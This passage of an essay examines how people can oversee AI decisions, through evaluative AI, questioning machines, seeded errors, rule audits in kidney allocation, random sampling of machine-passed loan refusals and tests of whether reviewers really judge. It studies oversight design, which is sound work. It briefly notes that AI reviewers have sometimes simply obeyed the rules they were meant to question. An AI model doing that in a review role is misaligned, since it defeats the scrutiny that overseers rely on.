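Le and colleagues asked 302 people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Those who saw a recommendation agreed with the AI's wrong answers 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw only evidence about every option. The second group took no longer, but rejected 24% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 18% for the first.

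Hiding the AI's recommendation looks worthwhile here only because the researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong half the time. If it were wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and people behaved the same way, hiding its recommendation would prevent at most about 10 errors and add about 63. The AI would have to be wrong in at least a quarter of cases for the method to reduce errors. Evidence alone can also mislead people. On one question, it pointed clearly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price.

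*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which 375 people estimated whether others earned more than the median income. Those who could ask an AI for evidence on either side were no more accurate than those without AI, and took about 10 seconds longer per case. Only 63% of them opened all the evidence. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 of the person's characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people working alone. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

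The way an AI helps reviewers may matter even when their accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of words contained a certain theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. All the groups were about equally accurate. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI, while those who saw only evidence used roughly the same standard as people without AI. Those who saw only evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

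All three experiments gave members of the public small tasks, whereas Miller meant the method for experts making important decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also recommends it where people have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, as most lenders' decisions are.

### Machines that ask questions

In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues propose a second machine that thinks "against" the person. It would look for the weakest evidence behind a planned decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing information that could change the answer, then question the person about what it finds.

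They describe a man of 40 with severe back pain. A decision tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sent him to a pain management programme, which did not cure him. A physiotherapist there suspected a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and an operation relieved his symptoms. A reflection machine might have prompted the surgeon to consider earlier why the man tended to lean forward when he walked. In the refused applicant's case, it might prompt the officer to consider whether she would have approved the loan if the applicant had stayed in her old job.

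In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a prototype that asks data-driven questions. Most doubted that it would help them reflect, because they already considered much of what it asked about. They thought it might help novices, or remind a tired doctor to check something. The researchers did not test whether it improved decisions. In an experiment described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), AI-generated questions may have made a task feel simpler by helping people to focus, but they did not significantly change how reliable people thought the AI was.

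Questions can also do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI agent guided people through several days of reflection and pressed them for decisions. The more often it asked, the more doubt they had at the end, while people who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed. An officer might drop a sound verdict because the machine keeps questioning it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people making investment decisions write out their own reasons first, and an AI then built on those. This approach may put less pressure on people.

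### Seeded errors

Unlike these methods, planting errors lets the lender check whether an officer is catching mistakes, because the lender already knows where the errors are. Airports do the same when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and tell the screeners afterwards what they missed.

Seeding may also improve performance. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In later experiments, published in 2007, they found that after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback, people kept finding rare targets even when the feedback stopped. An officer might start each morning with a set of short exercises, half of which contain known mistakes. Full files would take too long, since ten of them at twenty minutes each would fill most of the morning.

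Measuring an officer's catch rate well takes many seeded errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 out of 200, the range is about 74% to 85%. The lender should also seed sound decisions, because an officer who overturns every decision would catch every error.

Planted errors must resemble the system's own. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's real errors by her miss rate on planted ones. If a loan officer misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the real ones, the ratio is 3, and her blind spots overlap with the system's. To calculate the ratio, the lender has to find some of the real errors another way, such as a slow second review of a random sample.

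To test officers on refusals that followed the policy but were still wrong, the lender could ask several experienced people outside the company to judge the files, then use only the files they agreed on, with their judgment as the correct answer. The test would be fair, but it would cover only relatively clear cases.

### Practice and time

Scheduled work without AI is a remedy for forgetting. Cooke reports that Singapore's National University Health System introduced compulsory AI-free periods for clinicians, but gives no results. Aviation has more experience of this. In 2010, Matt Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand in a simulator. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

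Regular work without AI may not be enough on its own. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided performance fell even though they still did some examinations without AI. If it fell because they had stopped looking as carefully, more unaided sessions without feedback might not have helped. An officer who spends one morning a week on files without the system's verdict uses a tenth of her working time, but the lender gets independent verdicts that partly make up for it.

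Limiting caseloads gives reviewers less reason to rush. US regulations allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. In a small study from 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists missed something important in 10% of scans at normal speed and about 27% at double speed. But unless the lender hires more officers, a limit means that officers review fewer refusals, so somebody has to choose which ones.

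### Dividing an assessment

One way to choose is to give machines every question whose pass condition people can set in advance. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a set amount of noise is added to its pictures. A program can run that test. The audit must also include a judgement of whether the evidence is adequate for the conclusion, which may require other tests. For the lender, a program could check every month that the refusal rate for good payers under 30 is no more than two percentage points above the rate for older good payers. People would still have to choose the age cutoff, the two-point limit and the error rate to compare.

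Another way is to divide cases by their stakes. Ghanem suggests considering how serious an action's consequences are, whether it can be undone, how urgent it is, how easy it is to verify, and whether an opponent might try to exploit it. These criteria are for software security, and Ghanem presents the central claims behind them as hypotheses. A lender could send all large loan applications to human reviewers, because the file shows a loan's size. But a small loan to repair a car may matter a great deal to someone who needs it for work, and an assessor would have to read the application to find that out.

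A third way is to have people review the system's rules and leave most individual cases to the machine.

### Reviewing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors never reached a patient. Each kidney is offered to patients in ranked order, and it deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. Offering it out of order may save it, but bypasses people higher on the list. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models on past offers to predict which kidneys need to be offered out of order.

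The models estimate the probability, *p*, that somebody will accept a kidney within 100 offers. The researchers gave a cost of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and a cost of β to moving one that would have found a taker. The expected cost of leaving a kidney is 1 − *p* and that of moving it is β*p*, so the two are equal when

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

They set β at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds. A kidney with a lower probability should leave the sequence.

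Two of the models consist of rules that people can read. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for *p*, and a model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The system acts if both models recommend the same thing, or if one does and the other has no recommendation. Otherwise it defers to a person. In the study, a more complex model stood in for that person. The researchers compared the results with what had happened to 21,574 kidneys:

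| Readable models | Kidneys | Readable rules correct | Complex model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommended the same action | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the first made a recommendation | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the second made a recommendation | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither did, or they disagreed (deferred) | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

The rules settled 93.5% of the cases. Past decisions may have been mistaken, though, so Pollack and colleagues also wanted an audit of the 113 rules behind those recommendations. At half a day per rule, this would take an expert about 450 hours, compared with about 7,200 hours to review all 21,574 kidneys at twenty minutes each.

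The auditor kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and marked 8 for reconsideration. One of the eight moves a kidney out of sequence if it scores well on general quality but the donor's blood contained a lot of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys work badly. The auditor suggested leaving such kidneys in the sequence, because recent studies found that suddenly injured kidneys often do well after a transplant.

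The audit was a proof of concept, and no physician took part. An AI agent based on GPT-6 chose the medical literature and devised its own criteria. The researchers had told it to prioritize rules about creatinine, and six of the eight rules it marked concerned possible kidney injury, so the result doesn't show that it would have found the problem unprompted. The agent's reasoning also has a gap, because the rules predict whether hospitals will accept a kidney in time, and hospitals may refuse a good one. For one of the eight rules, the interval for acceptance within 100 offers ran from 7% to 32%. If such kidneys stay in the sequence and hospitals don't change their habits, many could go to waste. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that reversing this rule depends on clinicians changing what they accept.

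The method is still promising for a lender. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines while deciding cases, but someone assigned to review the twelve-month rule has permission to question it. Correcting the rule would also help every later applicant it affects. But a reviewer of rules can't see facts that no rule mentions, such as a letter about a change of job. The rules must also be readable, and here the readable system did 9.1% worse than the complex model, measured by the researchers' costs.

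### Who sorts the cases

The usual proposal is that machines should check and people should judge. The main difficulty is that deciding which cases need judgement may itself take judgement. If a machine sorts the cases and passes a refusal as routine, it has in effect decided that nothing in the file could make the refusal wrong. Most applicants would get no other assessment.

In the kidney study, the seemingly technical choice of β expresses how much a saved kidney matters compared with a patient's place in the queue. One rule has an interval from 0.499 to 0.663, which is entirely below the threshold of two-thirds, so the system moves the kidney. If β were 1, the threshold would be one-half, which is inside the interval, and the model would make no recommendation. The researchers' view of fairness therefore helped to determine which kidneys a person would see.

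The system also failed to send people the hardest cases. As the table shows, even the complex model did worse on the 3,060 kidneys that only one readable model had settled than on the 1,393 that the system deferred.

More seriously, the system defers when its prediction is uncertain, which is different from uncertainty about what ought to happen. A lender's system that worked the same way would never defer on the refused applicant, since eight months is certainly less than twelve. A machine evaluator that read her whole file would be better at choosing which files to refer. It would only have to detect that her reason for moving might matter, which is easier than deciding how much it matters. The lender could set it to refer every doubtful file, but it would save less time with each referral.

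The best way to address this difficulty is for people to review a random sample of the cases that the machine passed, so that the machine has no influence over which of them they see. US rules on cervical screening similarly require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a screener called negative, including some chosen at random.

If a share *q* of the passed refusals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

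$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 1%, the lender needs about 300 files for a 95% chance, which takes 100 hours at twenty minutes each. If *q* is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 files and 1,000 hours. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong refusal she sees. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 31% of the hardest errors. At that rate, the lender would need about 970 files instead of 300.

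Sampling can reveal a common fault in the sorting, but it will probably miss a rare one, and it doesn't help most of the people whose files aren't sampled. The machine still makes part of the decision, and people can only learn how well it does so and change its instructions.

### The refused loan under this scheme

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applications a week. A program runs the routine checks on all of them. A machine evaluator then reads each file and looks for anything that might have led the policy's writers to make an exception. Its prompt presents the policy as a document to question, because AI reviewers have sometimes obeyed the rules they were supposed to review.

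Suppose the evaluator refers 40 files. The lender adds 30 refusals drawn at random from the rest, 25 approved applications and 5 files with known answers, and gives all 100 to an officer without saying which are which. At twenty minutes each, the files take about 33 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the evaluator referred 900 files, the lender would need about nine officers.

The officer reads each file without the system's verdict and writes down her own, with a reason. She then sees the system's decision and the evaluator's evidence on both sides, and can change her verdict if she explains why. She has the authority to approve the loan. A person also reviews any disputed refusal, as the law often requires. Every few months, people who did not write the policy review its rules alongside the refusals that officers overturned.

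The refused applicant's file would probably be among the 40, because it includes her reason for changing jobs. If the evaluator missed it, the file would have about a 3% chance of being in the random sample, and otherwise she would have to complain. If officers kept approving applicants like her, the group reviewing the policy could add an exception, so later applicants would not need an officer to notice them.

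The lender also needs to know whether the officer is judging. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025) explain that researchers can measure mental engagement with brain recordings or pupil changes, but that this takes equipment and expertise. They propose a questionnaire instead. But an officer's own account is weak evidence, since people can feel they are doing well because a machine has made the task easy. Cooke would count how often somebody overrides the AI and later proves right. However, if an officer approves a loan that the system refused, repayment shows only that the system's forecast was wrong.

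The most informative test would use seeded refusals that follow the policy but experienced outsiders agree are wrong. An officer who only checks whether refusals follow the policy would uphold all of them. Paired files that differ only in the applicant's surname or her reason for leaving her last job can test a machine evaluator. They would also work for officers if each version went to a different officer. Officers who pass these tests and still uphold sound refusals are using judgement. The lender should give the machine evaluator the same files, and if it does as well as the officers, the officers' results are no reason to prefer a person.
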